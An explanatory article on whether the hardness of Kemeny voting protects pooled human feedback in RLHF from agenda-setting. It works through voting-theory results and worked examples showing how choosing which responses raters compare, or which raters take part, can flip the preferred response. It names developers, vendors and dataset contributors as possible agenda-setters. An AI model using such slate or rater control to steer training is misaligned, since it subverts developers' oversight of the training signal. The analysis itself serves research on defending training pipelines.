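# Does the computational hardness of Kemeny voting protect pooled human feedback for AI training from agenda-setting?

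## What are pooled feedback, Kemeny aggregation and agenda-setting?

Kemeny aggregation merges many rankings of the same items into one by choosing the ordering that disagrees least, in total, with the rankings people submitted. It comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Under this rule, it can be very hard for a computer to work out who won, and harder still to work out how to rig the result by changing who stands in the election. Voting theorists have long treated this kind of difficulty as a possible protection against cheating.

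That protection might now matter in AI training. Developers of language models collect people's comparisons of the models' answers, pool them, and train the models towards the answers that the pooled comparisons favour. Somebody has to choose which answers each person compares, and that choice can determine the outcome even if everyone votes honestly.

### From comparisons to a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a prompt, meaning whatever a user might type, and a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer gathers several responses to the prompt, some written by people and others generated by the model (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). The responses shown to raters form the slate. Raters are usually paid workers,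 though another AI model can stand in for them. They either pick the better of two responses or rank a longer slate. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers often split a ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies, so one ranking of four responses becomes six comparisons.

The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to any response to any prompt. Responses like the ones raters preferred should score higher. The developer then trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy at this stage. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues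 set out, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. With $\beta$ at 5, if one response scores one point above another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 148. Small errors in the scores can therefore cause large differences in behaviour, and it matters a good deal which of two responses the pool puts first, even if the raters were almost evenly split.

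Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone to finish training a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one stage alongside training on example answers and training on tasks where a program can check the result. A program can test whether code runs, for example, so raters don't need to vote on it. Raters' opinions matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to define.

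### Why this is an election

Much of RLHF assumes that raters want the same thing and differ only through occasional mistakes, so that pooling their verdicts averages out the noise. That assumption fails when raters disagree because they have different values, since giving each response a single score then means deciding whose preference gives way. A procedure for deciding this is a voting rule, whatever the developer calls it, and different rules can give very different results. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

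In terms of voting theory, a rater is a voter, a response is a candidate, and the slate for one prompt is the list of candidates in one election. The chair is the official who decides who may stand and who may vote. The equivalent in AI training is the agenda-setter, whoever decides which responses raters compare or which raters take part.

The comparison between RLHF and voting is imperfect. The main contrast in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) is that an ordinary election has a fixed list of candidates, whom every voter can rank, while RLHF has an endless supply of possible responses, and each rater sees only a small part of it, often for prompts that someone picked by hand. An election also only has to produce a winner, while RLHF has to produce a scoring function that extends to responses nobody has judged. The comparison therefore works best one prompt at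 a time, when several raters have judged the same set of responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a separate step in the pipeline where the developer combines several raters' verdicts on an output, for instance by majority rule, before training the reward model. Kemeny's rule could be used to combine them, although standard reward modelling behaves more like the Borda count, an older points system.

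Coyne also asks what raters are for, and the answer determines whether a developer who chooses the slate to get a particular result is attacking the process. If raters only extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, a developer who dislikes a verdict can overrule it and has no reason to rig the slate. But raters may instead supply independent evidence, or decide with some authority as a representative sample of the public. In that case, a developer who picks slates to get a particular answer spoils the evidence or takes the decision away from the people meant to make it. An outsider who does the same is a problem whatever the raters' role.

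### The Kemeny ranking

Take two rankings of the same items and count the pairs that they put in opposite orders. This count is the Kendall tau distance. The rankings P, R, Q and R, Q, P disagree about P and R and about P and Q, but both have R above Q, so the distance between them is 2. A Kemeny ranking is one with the smallest total distance to all the raters' rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, write the total for a ranking $>$ as

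$$\sum_{a > b} N(b,a)$$

where $N(b,a)$ is the number of voters who prefer $b$ to $a$. In words: go through every pair, count the raters whom the ranking contradicts on that pair, and add up the counts. A response at the top of a Kemeny ranking is a Kemeny winner. There can be more than one. The same paper has an example with three voters and four candidates in which three rankings tie on six disagreements, each with a different candidate on top.

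The sum can also be written in terms of majority margins, which makes it easier to see how someone could exploit the rule. For any two responses, the majority margin is the number of raters who prefer the more popular one minus the number who prefer the other. A ranking that sides with the majority on a pair contradicts only the minority, and reversing that pair adds the margin to the number of raters contradicted. A Kemeny ranking therefore minimizes the total margin of the majorities it overrides.

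A response that beats every other in pairwise majority votes is called the Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule always ranks it first, because if it were any lower, swapping it with the response directly above would reduce the total disagreement with the raters. There may be no Condorcet winner, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each rater is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and any ranking of the three responses must override at least one majority.

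### Nine raters and a third response

Suppose nine raters judge responses to one prompt. Four would rank the responses P, R, Q, from best to worst. Three would rank them R, Q, P, and two would rank them Q, P, R. At first, only P and Q are on the slate. Five raters prefer Q to P, so Q wins, and the developer will train the model towards Q.

An agenda-setter who favours P now adds R. P beats R by 6 to 3, R beats Q by 7 to 2, and Q still beats P by 5 to 4, so the three responses form a Condorcet cycle. They can be ranked in six orders, and the table shows the number of disagreements for each.

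| Ranking | Over P and Q | Over P and R | Over Q and R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, R, Q | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| R, Q, P | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| R, P, Q | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Q, P, R | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| P, Q, R | 5 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Q, R, P | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |

The ranking P, R, Q has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters' votes, so P wins. Only the slate changed, and the five raters who preferred Q to P still do.

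The margins explain why it worked. Siding with the majority on every pair would mean 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 disagreements, but the cycle makes that impossible. The best ranking overrides the narrowest majority, Q's one-vote lead over P, which brings the total to 10. The next best overrides P's three-vote lead over R instead, for a total of 12. R has to lose to P and beat Q convincingly, but it does not need to win or even be a good response.

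This also limits what an agenda-setter can do. If Q beats both P and the newcomer, then Q is the Condorcet winner of the larger slate and stays on top. With an odd number of raters, no pair ties, so new responses can move P above Q only by completing a cycle. Either P must beat a response that beats Q, or a longer chain of majority wins must lead from P back to Q.

Switching to another voting rule would not remove the problem. In the nine-rater cycle, every response loses to one of the other two, so whichever one a rule selects, an agenda-setter can delete the response it beats and leave it facing the one that beats it. Conitzer and colleagues draw a more general lesson from Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. If a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences and is not a dictatorship, it must let the order of A and B depend partly on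 how people rank other options. No reasonable rule can therefore make agenda-setting impossible, but one might make it difficult.

### Control, manipulation and bribery

Adding R is an example of control, which means changing an election's outcome by adding, deleting or partitioning candidates or voters while every vote stays sincere. An agenda-setter can also remove raters. With only P and Q on the slate, dropping two of the five raters who prefer Q turns a 5 to 4 defeat for P into a 4 to 3 win.

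In manipulation, the voters themselves cheat by casting insincere votes. With all three responses on the slate, P wins, which is the worst result for the three raters who rank R first and P last. If those three pretend to prefer Q to R, Q beats both P and R by 5 to 4 and wins, so they get their second choice instead of their last. In bribery, someone pays voters to change their ballots. On the two-response slate, a briber who wants P to win needs to pay only one of Q's five supporters.

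A developer who checks raters for honesty might catch manipulation or bribery, but those checks can't detect control, because the raters are telling the truth. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because RLHF has a huge number of alternatives and its outcome is a scoring rule. Even if they are right, control remains a concern because it doesn't require raters to vote strategically.

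The attacks also call for different planning. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that manipulators who want a Kemeny election to produce a particular ranking do best by voting for that ranking. When the attack is deleting voters, removing whoever disagrees most with the desired result does not always work. In one election with five voters, three rank the candidates a, b, c, one ranks them a, c, b, and one ranks them c, b, a. The chair wants a, c, b and may delete one voter. Deleting the c, b, a voter, who disagrees most with that ranking, does not achieve it. Deleting one of the a, b, c voters does, because it leaves b and c tied at two votes each.

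### Who holds the agenda-setter's position

The developer is the most obvious agenda-setter. Coyne lists decisions that pipeline designers have to make, including how many raters to hire, what qualifications to require, whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers, and how to combine the verdicts. A chair who wanted to rig an election would ask for much the same powers, but the developer needs them for ordinary reasons, because raters' time is expensive and some raters are more reliable than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, presents data collection as a problem of experimental design, where the aim is to assign comparisons to raters so as to learn as much as possible about the reward function on a limited budget. Algorithms already exist for choosing both the comparisons and the raters, and an agenda-setter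 could use them to favour a particular outcome instead.

Developers also buy much of this work from other companies. According to Lambert, a large industry sells RLHF training and related methods as a service, and Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge among the services researchers have used to recruit raters. A company that supplies the raters can influence who votes, and if it also supplies the responses, it can influence which options they vote on.

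An outsider may be able to influence a model without even having a contract with its developers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after its initial phase, involved no new annotation. Its developers considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts, chose one, and used an openly available reward model for all the scoring. Whoever assembled the comparisons used to train that reward model had settled the slates before the Rufus-Air developers began. People who contribute responses to a public dataset can likewise influence models whose developers they have never dealt with.

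### Hard in the worst case

*Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2018) defines the agenda-setter's task for candidates in general. Applied to responses, the task starts with a slate, a pool of spare responses, every rater's ranking of all of them, a favourite, and a limit on how many spares the agenda-setter may add. The problem is to decide whether any permitted addition makes the favourite a winner. In the nine-rater example, the pool contains only R, so checking six totals by hand is enough. With twenty spares and a limit of five, there are 21,700 possible additions, counting the option of adding nothing. Each one creates a new Kemeny election to solve, and the number of possible orders rises from six for three responses to 3,628,800 for ten.

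Trying every possibility soon takes too long, so it matters whether a faster method exists. Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another is a problem of this type.

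Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that NP-complete problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that they differ at 96 per cent. He lowered it slightly after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that one standard NP-complete problem needs time that grows exponentially. If P and NP differ, the time NP-complete problems need still grows faster than any fixed power of the input size, though perhaps less steeply than many researchers had assumed.

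These hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that solves every instance of the problem, but leave open how many instances are hard and whether those include the ones that come up in practice. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP could differ while existing solvers "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". The nine-rater election, for example, is an instance of a very hard problem, but solving it took a few additions.

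Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved that, in Kemeny elections, deciding whether adding candidates can make a favourite win is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems and, on a standard conjecture, harder. An agenda-setter looking for extra responses that would make a favourite win therefore has no known fast method that works every time.

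## How can computational hardness protect a vote?

Voting theorists turned to computation after Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant voting system can rule out strategic voting unless it involves chance. Mark Satterthwaite published a version of the theorem two years later. Conitzer and Walsh state it precisely in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. If a rule always names a single winner from three or more alternatives, and voters can rank the alternatives in any order, then either one fixed voter always gets their first choice, or some alternative can never win, or a voter can sometimes gain by lying.

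For example, three voters each vote for one alternative, and alphabetical order breaks ties. The first votes for a and the second for b. The third prefers c to b and b to a. If the third voter honestly votes for c, the result is a three-way tie, which goes to a, that voter's worst outcome, but if the third voter votes for b, b wins.

The theorem can be avoided when voters' preferences follow certain patterns. If the alternatives lie along a line, such as possible tax rates, and every voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, then choosing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. But a designer can't make people's preferences fit that pattern. Choosing the winner partly by chance doesn't help much either. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a lottery is safe from strategic voting only if it picks among rules that either depend on one voter's ballot or allow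 only two possible winners.

### Making insincere votes hard to plan

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted that manipulation would always be possible and asked how much computation it takes. Many familiar rules require very little. Suppose a voter knows everyone else's ballot and wants c to win. She ranks c first, then fills each following place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking c. If no candidate fits, she stops. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that this procedure finds a ballot that makes c win, whenever one exists, under plurality (most first places wins), the Borda count, and Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by its head-to-head wins minus its losses.

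They also found that the procedure fails on second-order Copeland, which breaks ties by comparing the total Copeland scores of the candidates each tied candidate has beaten. Chess federations used versions of this rule to separate players on equal points. Under it, a voter who helps her favourite may also raise the scores of candidates a rival has beaten, and so help the rival. They proved that deciding whether any ballot makes c win is NP-complete, although finding the winner is easy. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, is also hard to manipulate.

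Bartholdi and colleagues wrote that a voting method should be "easy to use but hard to abuse". Kemeny's rule doesn't meet the first half of that standard, because computing the winner can itself be hard.

### Seven ways to control an election

The same three researchers then turned from dishonest voters to dishonest chairs. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, which reached a journal in 1992, described seven things a chair might do to make a favourite the sole winner:

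- add candidates from a pool of spares;
- delete candidates;
- partition the candidates, so that one group competes in a preliminary round and its winner joins the other group in the final;
- partition the candidates for a run-off, where both groups hold preliminary rounds and the two winners meet;
- add voters from a pool of people who have not yet registered;
- delete voters;
- partition the voters into two committees, each of which nominates a candidate, before everyone votes on the nominees.

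Most of these have a counterpart in AI training. For example, a developer partitions candidates by screening some of the responses in a first round and sending the best one to a second.

The paper classifies each combination of a voting rule and a type of control. A rule is immune if the chair can never use that type of control to turn a losing candidate into the sole winner. Otherwise it is susceptible. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a fast algorithm can always tell whether the chair has a winning move, and resistant if telling is NP-complete. Under a resistant rule, the chair may still have a winning move, and the only obstacle is finding it. Resistance therefore doesn't mean that control is rare or that it usually fails.

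The original version of the first problem lets the chair add as many spare candidates as they like. Later researchers introduced a limit to match the other problems, according to *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026). The limit doesn't change whether plurality is resistant or vulnerable, but it does change the result for the rule of the 13th-century philosopher Ramon Llull, which gives a candidate a point for every head-to-head contest it wins or ties. *Using Complexity to Protect Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) reports that Llull's rule is resistant with the limit and vulnerable without it.

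Some procedures offer no protection. Bartholdi and colleagues considered a chair who runs a series of two-way votes, with each winner staying on to face the next challenger. If a chain of majority wins leads from the chair's favourite to every other candidate, the chair can make the favourite win by bringing candidates in by the length of their chain, longest first. In the nine-rater cycle, P beats R and R beats Q, so a chair who favours P starts with Q against R. R wins 7 to 2 and then loses to P by 6 to 3. A chair who favours Q starts with P against R. P wins and then loses to Q.

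### Why adding candidates is hard under plurality

To prove that a problem is hard, computer scientists usually show that a fast method for it would also solve some other problem already known to be hard. Bartholdi and colleagues used Hitting Set, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a small group can include at least one member of every set on a list. Their example has five elements, numbered 1 to 5, a group of at most two, and these nine sets:

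{1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,5}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,5}, {2,3,4}, {2,3,5}, {2,4,5}, {3,4,5}

The only answer is {2,5}. A pair misses a set only when that set consists of the other three elements, and {1,3,4} is the only one of the ten possible triples that isn't on the list, so every other pair misses a set. There are only ten pairs to try with five elements, but more than 10²⁰ possible groups of 20 with 100 elements.

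Next, we build an election in which the chair has to solve this puzzle. Three candidates are already standing: c, the chair's favourite; c′, the current leader; and d. Each of the five elements becomes a spare candidate. Each voter votes for whichever standing candidate they rank highest.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 13 | c first |
| 12 | c′ first |
| 15 | d first |
| 9, one for each set | the spares in that set, then c′ |
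| 5, one for each spare | that spare, then c |
| 5, one for each spare | that spare, then c′ |

(The authors' printed example has 16 voters for d, but their formula gives 15, and with 16 the favourite could only tie.)

With no spares on the ballot, c′ has 26 votes, c has 18 and d has 15. Each spare the chair adds takes one vote from c and one from c′ through the last two groups in the table, so the gap between them stays the same. Only the nine voters who stand for sets can close it, and each of them leaves c′ only if the chair adds a spare from their set. Since c is eight votes behind and needs to finish ahead, all nine must leave. But c must also beat d, which keeps its 15 votes whichever spares the chair adds, so c can lose at most two of its 18. The chair must therefore hit all nine sets with at most two spares.

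| Spares added | c | c′ | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 26 | 15 | c′ wins |
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 15 | c and c′ tie |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 15 | 14 | 15 | c and d tie |
| 2 and 5 | 16 | 15 | 15 | c wins |

The spares never get enough votes to win. Adding 1 and 2 fails because the voter for {3,4,5} still votes for c′. Adding 1, 2 and 3 hits every set but takes one vote too many from c.

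The same recipe turns any Hitting Set puzzle into an election. For $n$ sets, $m$ elements and a group of at most $K$ elements, the election has $2n-m$ voters for c, $2n-m-1$ for c′ and $2n-K-1$ for d, plus one voter for each set and two for each element. Writing out the election takes little time, so if a chair had a fast method for deciding which candidates to add, that method could also be used to solve Hitting Set quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

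Bartholdi and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way candidates interact. Under plurality, a new candidate's effect on the result depends on who else has joined, because newcomers take votes from one another as well as from the existing candidates. Each new voter, by contrast, adds one vote to one candidate regardless of who else votes, so a chair who wants to add voters only has to count supporters. Plurality is therefore resistant to control by adding or deleting candidates but vulnerable to control by adding or deleting voters.

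### Condorcet voting has the opposite strengths

The second rule, Condorcet voting, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and nobody otherwise. It is immune to control by adding candidates, because if c loses to somebody, c still loses to them after others join. The chair can easily work out whether deleting candidates will make c win, by counting the candidates that c fails to beat and removing them all if the limit allows.

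Condorcet voting has this immunity only because it can elect nobody. In the nine-rater example, adding R makes P the Kemeny winner. Under Condorcet voting, adding R stops Q from winning but leaves no winner, so P doesn't benefit. A developer who needs a winner for every prompt therefore can't have this immunity.

Choosing voters, by contrast, is hard for the chair under Condorcet voting, because each voter affects every head-to-head contest. The proof uses another NP-complete problem, which asks whether some of the triples on a list can cover every element exactly once. In an example with 12 rivals, one registered voter ranks all 12 above c. The chair may add up to four voters from a pool, each of whom ranks three rivals above c and the rest below. If the four chosen triples cover all 12 rivals without overlap, c beats each rival by 3 votes to 2. If two of the triples share a rival, that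 rival beats c by 3 to 2. Adding fewer than four voters never works. The chair must therefore find an exact cover, and nobody knows a fast way to do that as the number of rivals grows.

Under plurality, controlling the result is computationally hard by choosing the responses but easy by choosing the raters. An agenda-setter may be able to choose both and could therefore control the result through the raters, which weakens hardness as a defence.

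### Blocking a candidate

Some chairs only want to make a particular candidate lose. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, call this destructive control, and they call making a favourite win constructive control. They worked out the verdicts for the same seven methods. In the table, "elect" means constructive control and "block" means destructive control.

| Control by | Plurality: elect | Plurality: block | Condorcet: elect | Condorcet: block |
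|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | resistant | resistant | immune | vulnerable |
| Deleting candidates | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | immune |
| Partitioning candidates (both kinds) | resistant | resistant | vulnerable | immune |
| Adding or deleting voters | vulnerable | vulnerable | resistant | vulnerable |
| Partitioning voters | depends on ties | depends on ties | resistant | vulnerable |

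Under Condorcet voting, every method that is hard or impossible to use for electing a favourite is easy to use for blocking an opponent. A chair who is choosing voters to make c win must find a single set of voters with which c beats every rival. To block c, the chair needs only one rival who ties with c, and can check the rivals one at a time.

The entry for partitioning voters depends on how ties in a committee are handled. Plurality is vulnerable if nobody in a tie goes forward, but resistant if everyone in the tie does, because many more line-ups for the final become possible.

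Later researchers looked for rules that resist more types of control. Faliszewski and colleagues report that Copeland's rule resists every constructive type and every type that works through voters, though a chair can still easily block a candidate by changing the slate. They also describe an artificial rule, made by combining other rules, that resists all 22 types they consider, but they doubt that voters would find it transparent enough to accept.

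### What the proofs assume

The chair in these models knows every voter's full ranking, including where each voter would place candidates who are not yet standing. Bartholdi and colleagues call this assumption "not intended to be realistic, but rather to be conservative". If an attack is hard to plan with perfect information, it shouldn't be easier with less. Hemaspaandra and colleagues argue more formally that full information is a special case of any model that allows partial information, so the hardness carries over to the general model. A finding of vulnerability doesn't carry over in the same way, because a chair who has to guess at preferences may fail even where the calculation is easy. How much an agenda-setter can learn about raters therefore still matters.

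The proofs also establish only worst-case hardness. Bartholdi and colleagues warned that NP-completeness "does not say whether a specific instance is difficult". The chair's work often grows exponentially with the number of candidates, but if that number is capped, the problem is technically easy because the chair can try everything. Bartholdi and colleagues' Hitting Set election has five spare candidates, so there are only 32 possible additions. They also could not show that a typical election is hard to control, partly because nobody could define one.

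Their case for practical protection rested on the experience of people in many fields, who had found large NP-complete problems very slow to solve, and on cryptographers' use of that difficulty. The comparison with cryptography is weaker than it sounds, because a code has to be hard to break nearly every time someone uses it, and a worst-case proof can't guarantee that. The 1989 paper had already acknowledged this, and also that effective shortcuts might exist. It noted in its defence that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too, because it proves that manipulable elections exist without showing how common they are.

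A chair might also settle for a plan that works but makes more changes than necessary. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, argue that hardness protects an election only if finding such approximate attacks is hard too. Under plurality, the protection against adding candidates meets this standard. The Hitting Set proof sets no limit on additions, so finding any set of spare candidates that works is hard, whatever its size. Deleting candidates is different, because a chair can always succeed by removing everyone except the preferred candidate. A fast method keeps the number of deletions within a certain factor of the minimum, although that factor grows with the size of the election.

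All the rules in this early work have winners that are easy to compute. A chair can therefore quickly check whether a proposed attack works, which places the control problems in NP. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, the same was true of every voting system whose control problems researchers had studied before Kemeny's. Under Kemeny voting, even checking whether an attack has worked can be hard.

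## What has been proved about attacking Kemeny elections?

To rig a Kemeny election, an agenda-setter has to run one search inside another. The outer search looks for a slate that might make their favourite win. The inner search checks that no ranking of that slate fits the raters' votes better than the best ranking with the favourite on top. Plurality requires no inner search, because counting first places determines the winner.

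Written out in full, an attack by adding responses works if there is a set of additions $A$, and a ranking $X$ of the enlarged slate with the favourite in first place, such that every ranking $Y$ of the same slate has at least as many disagreements with the raters as $X$. In symbols, with $K$ for the total number of disagreements:

$$\exists A \;\; \exists X \;\; \forall Y : \;\; K(X) \le K(Y)$$

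Comparing $X$ with one particular $Y$ is quick. The difficulty comes from following "there is" with "every". A completed grid is enough to convince someone that a Sudoku has a solution, but $A$ and $X$ are not enough here, because the recipient would still have to rule out every possible $Y$.

Complexity theorists classify problems by these switches. NP contains the problems of deciding whether a solution of some kind exists. coNP contains the problems of deciding whether every possibility passes some test, so a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems of deciding whether there is a choice that no reply can defeat. Further switches lead to higher classes, and all these classes together form the polynomial hierarchy.

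### Working out who won

The inner search is hard even by itself. Suppose a solver could instantly answer any NP question, and someone wanted to know whether P wins the nine-rater election with all three responses on the slate. Nine raters and three pairs allow at most 27 disagreements, so for every $k$ from 0 to 27, they would ask the solver whether some ranking has at most $k$ disagreements and whether some ranking with P on top does. Both answers change from no to yes at $k = 10$, so P wins. With Q on top, the second answer changes only at $k = 14$, so Q loses.

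That makes 56 questions, and none depends on the answer to another, so they can all go to the solver in one batch. Θ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that become easy with one such batch. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that the Kemeny winner problem is complete for this class, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in it. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) lists two other rules whose winner problems are at the same level, Dodgson's and Young's. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on voters' ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Young's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to beat or tie with everyone else.

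Finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard even with very few raters. With two, either rater's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking, so there is nothing to compute. In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a proof that the problem is NP-hard with four raters, and asked whether it is also NP-hard with three. The question stayed open until *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proved that it is. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the proof in about four hours, starting from a proof for five raters that it had found earlier. Peters simplified the proof and, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

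Madarasi (2026) independently reached the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* and also showed that the winner problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete with three voters. Kemeny elections can therefore be hard even with a small panel of raters, if the slate is long enough.

Madarasi shows that the Kemeny ranking is easy to compute if more than two-thirds of the raters are on the same side for every pair of responses, but that if the required share is two-thirds or lower, the worst case is as hard as it is without any such agreement. The first result has a short proof. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with more than two-thirds of the raters. Fewer than a third of the raters are missing from each majority, so at least one rater belongs to all three. But that rater would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking allows. So there are no cycles,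 and the majorities give the ranking. If this level of agreement extends to the spare responses too, adding responses can never make a losing favourite win, because that would take a cycle.

### From winners to control

Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved an upper limit on how hard control can be. For any voting rule, control is in NP with an oracle for that rule's winner problem, meaning an imaginary device that answers any question of that type in a single step. The proof is to guess the chair's move and then ask the oracle whether the favourite wins. The argument covers every standard type of control, including control meant to stop a candidate from winning. If the chair partitions the election, the oracle also determines who reaches the final.

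Control is in NP under plurality because the winner can be computed quickly without an oracle. Under Kemeny's rule, the oracle has to solve a Θ₂ᵖ problem to find the winner, and NP with such an oracle equals Σ₂ᵖ. Kemeny control is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ, and it would be in NP if the developer replaced the exact rule with a fast approximate one.

Control is also at least as hard as the winner problem, because a chair who may not add any candidates still needs to know whether the favourite wins. That left open whether choosing the slate makes the problem harder. Control might have been only as hard as finding the winner, at Θ₂ᵖ, or as hard as Σ₂ᵖ allows. Theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

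Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved that several types of control are Σ₂ᵖ-complete for Kemeny elections. The table gives their results for a chair who wants a favourite candidate to win, where a tie for first place counts as a win.

| Type of control | Status under Kemeny's rule |
|---|---|
| Adding candidates | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Deleting candidates, when some are protected | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with four voters |
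| Deleting candidates, when none are protected | conjectured Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Adding voters who rank every candidate | conjectured Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Adding voters who may leave candidates out | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Deleting voters | conjectured Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Partitioning candidates or voters | conjectured Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The conjecture extends to blocking a candidate, and to Dodgson's and Young's rules. For Young's rule, the paper proves the cases of adding and deleting voters, and for Dodgson's, adding and deleting candidates. These were the first natural election problems shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Ronald de Haan had published a similar result in 2017 for a relative of Kemeny's rule that pools yes-or-no judgements on logically connected issues. But that framework can express many situations that an ordinary election can't, so hardness there doesn't imply hardness for elections.

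The chair has to leave the protected candidates in the table on the ballot. A developer would be in this position if they could filter out model-generated responses but had to keep the human-written ones. If the chair can delete anyone, more attacks are possible, and the known proof no longer works.

All these results assume that the chair decides on all the candidates at once. Control can be even harder when candidates appear one at a time and the chair must decide on each immediately. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* cites a proof that this version can be PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

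### How the proof works

The proof for adding candidates starts from a problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete and turns it into a Kemeny election in three steps. In this problem, one player sets some of the variables in a logical formula to true or false, and an opponent then sets the rest to try to make the whole formula true. The problem is to decide whether the first player can choose values that leave the opponent no way to succeed. Similarly, an agenda-setter must choose a slate that leaves no ranking better than the favourite's.

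Here is an example from the paper, with repeated terms removed. The first player sets x and the opponent sets y:

(x or y) and (not x or not y) and (not x or y)

The first player should set x to true. The second bracket is then true only if y is false, and the third only if y is true, so the opponent cannot make both true. If x were false, the opponent could make every bracket true by setting y to true.

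The first step turns the game into a question about a graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. The graph for this formula contains:

- two points for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", with a line between them;
- four points for each bracket, all joined to one another. Three of them stand for the bracket's terms (one term appears twice if there are only two), and each has a line to the variable point that would make it true;
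- one special point, s, with a line to the fourth point of every bracket.

Any cover must include at least one of the two points for each variable and at least three of the four for each bracket. It can leave out a bracket's remaining point only if it includes that point's neighbour outside the bracket. If some choice of values makes the formula true, the cover can include the matching variable points and leave out a true term from each bracket. The cover then includes all the fourth points, so every line to s has an end in the cover and s is unnecessary. If no choice of values makes the formula true, any cover needs at least one extra point, and s can be that point. So s belongs to some smallest cover exactly when the opponent fails.

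The first player makes their choice by adding spare points. Each of the two points for x has a spare which, if added, is connected only to that point, by a single line. Adding the spare for "x is true" creates a new line to cover, and covering it with the point "x is true" is always at least as good as covering it with the spare. Suppose the first player may add at most one spare. If they add none, or the one for "x is false", the smallest covers have 11 points and none of them includes s. If they add the one for "x is true", the smallest covers have 12 points and some of them include s.

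The second and third steps turn points into candidates. Each point becomes a pair: a point F, for example, becomes the candidates F1 and F2, and a majority prefers F1 to F2. Each line becomes two majorities. A line between F and A means that F2 beats A1 and A2 beats F1, which creates a Condorcet cycle:

F1 beats F2, F2 beats A1, A1 beats A2, A2 beats F1.

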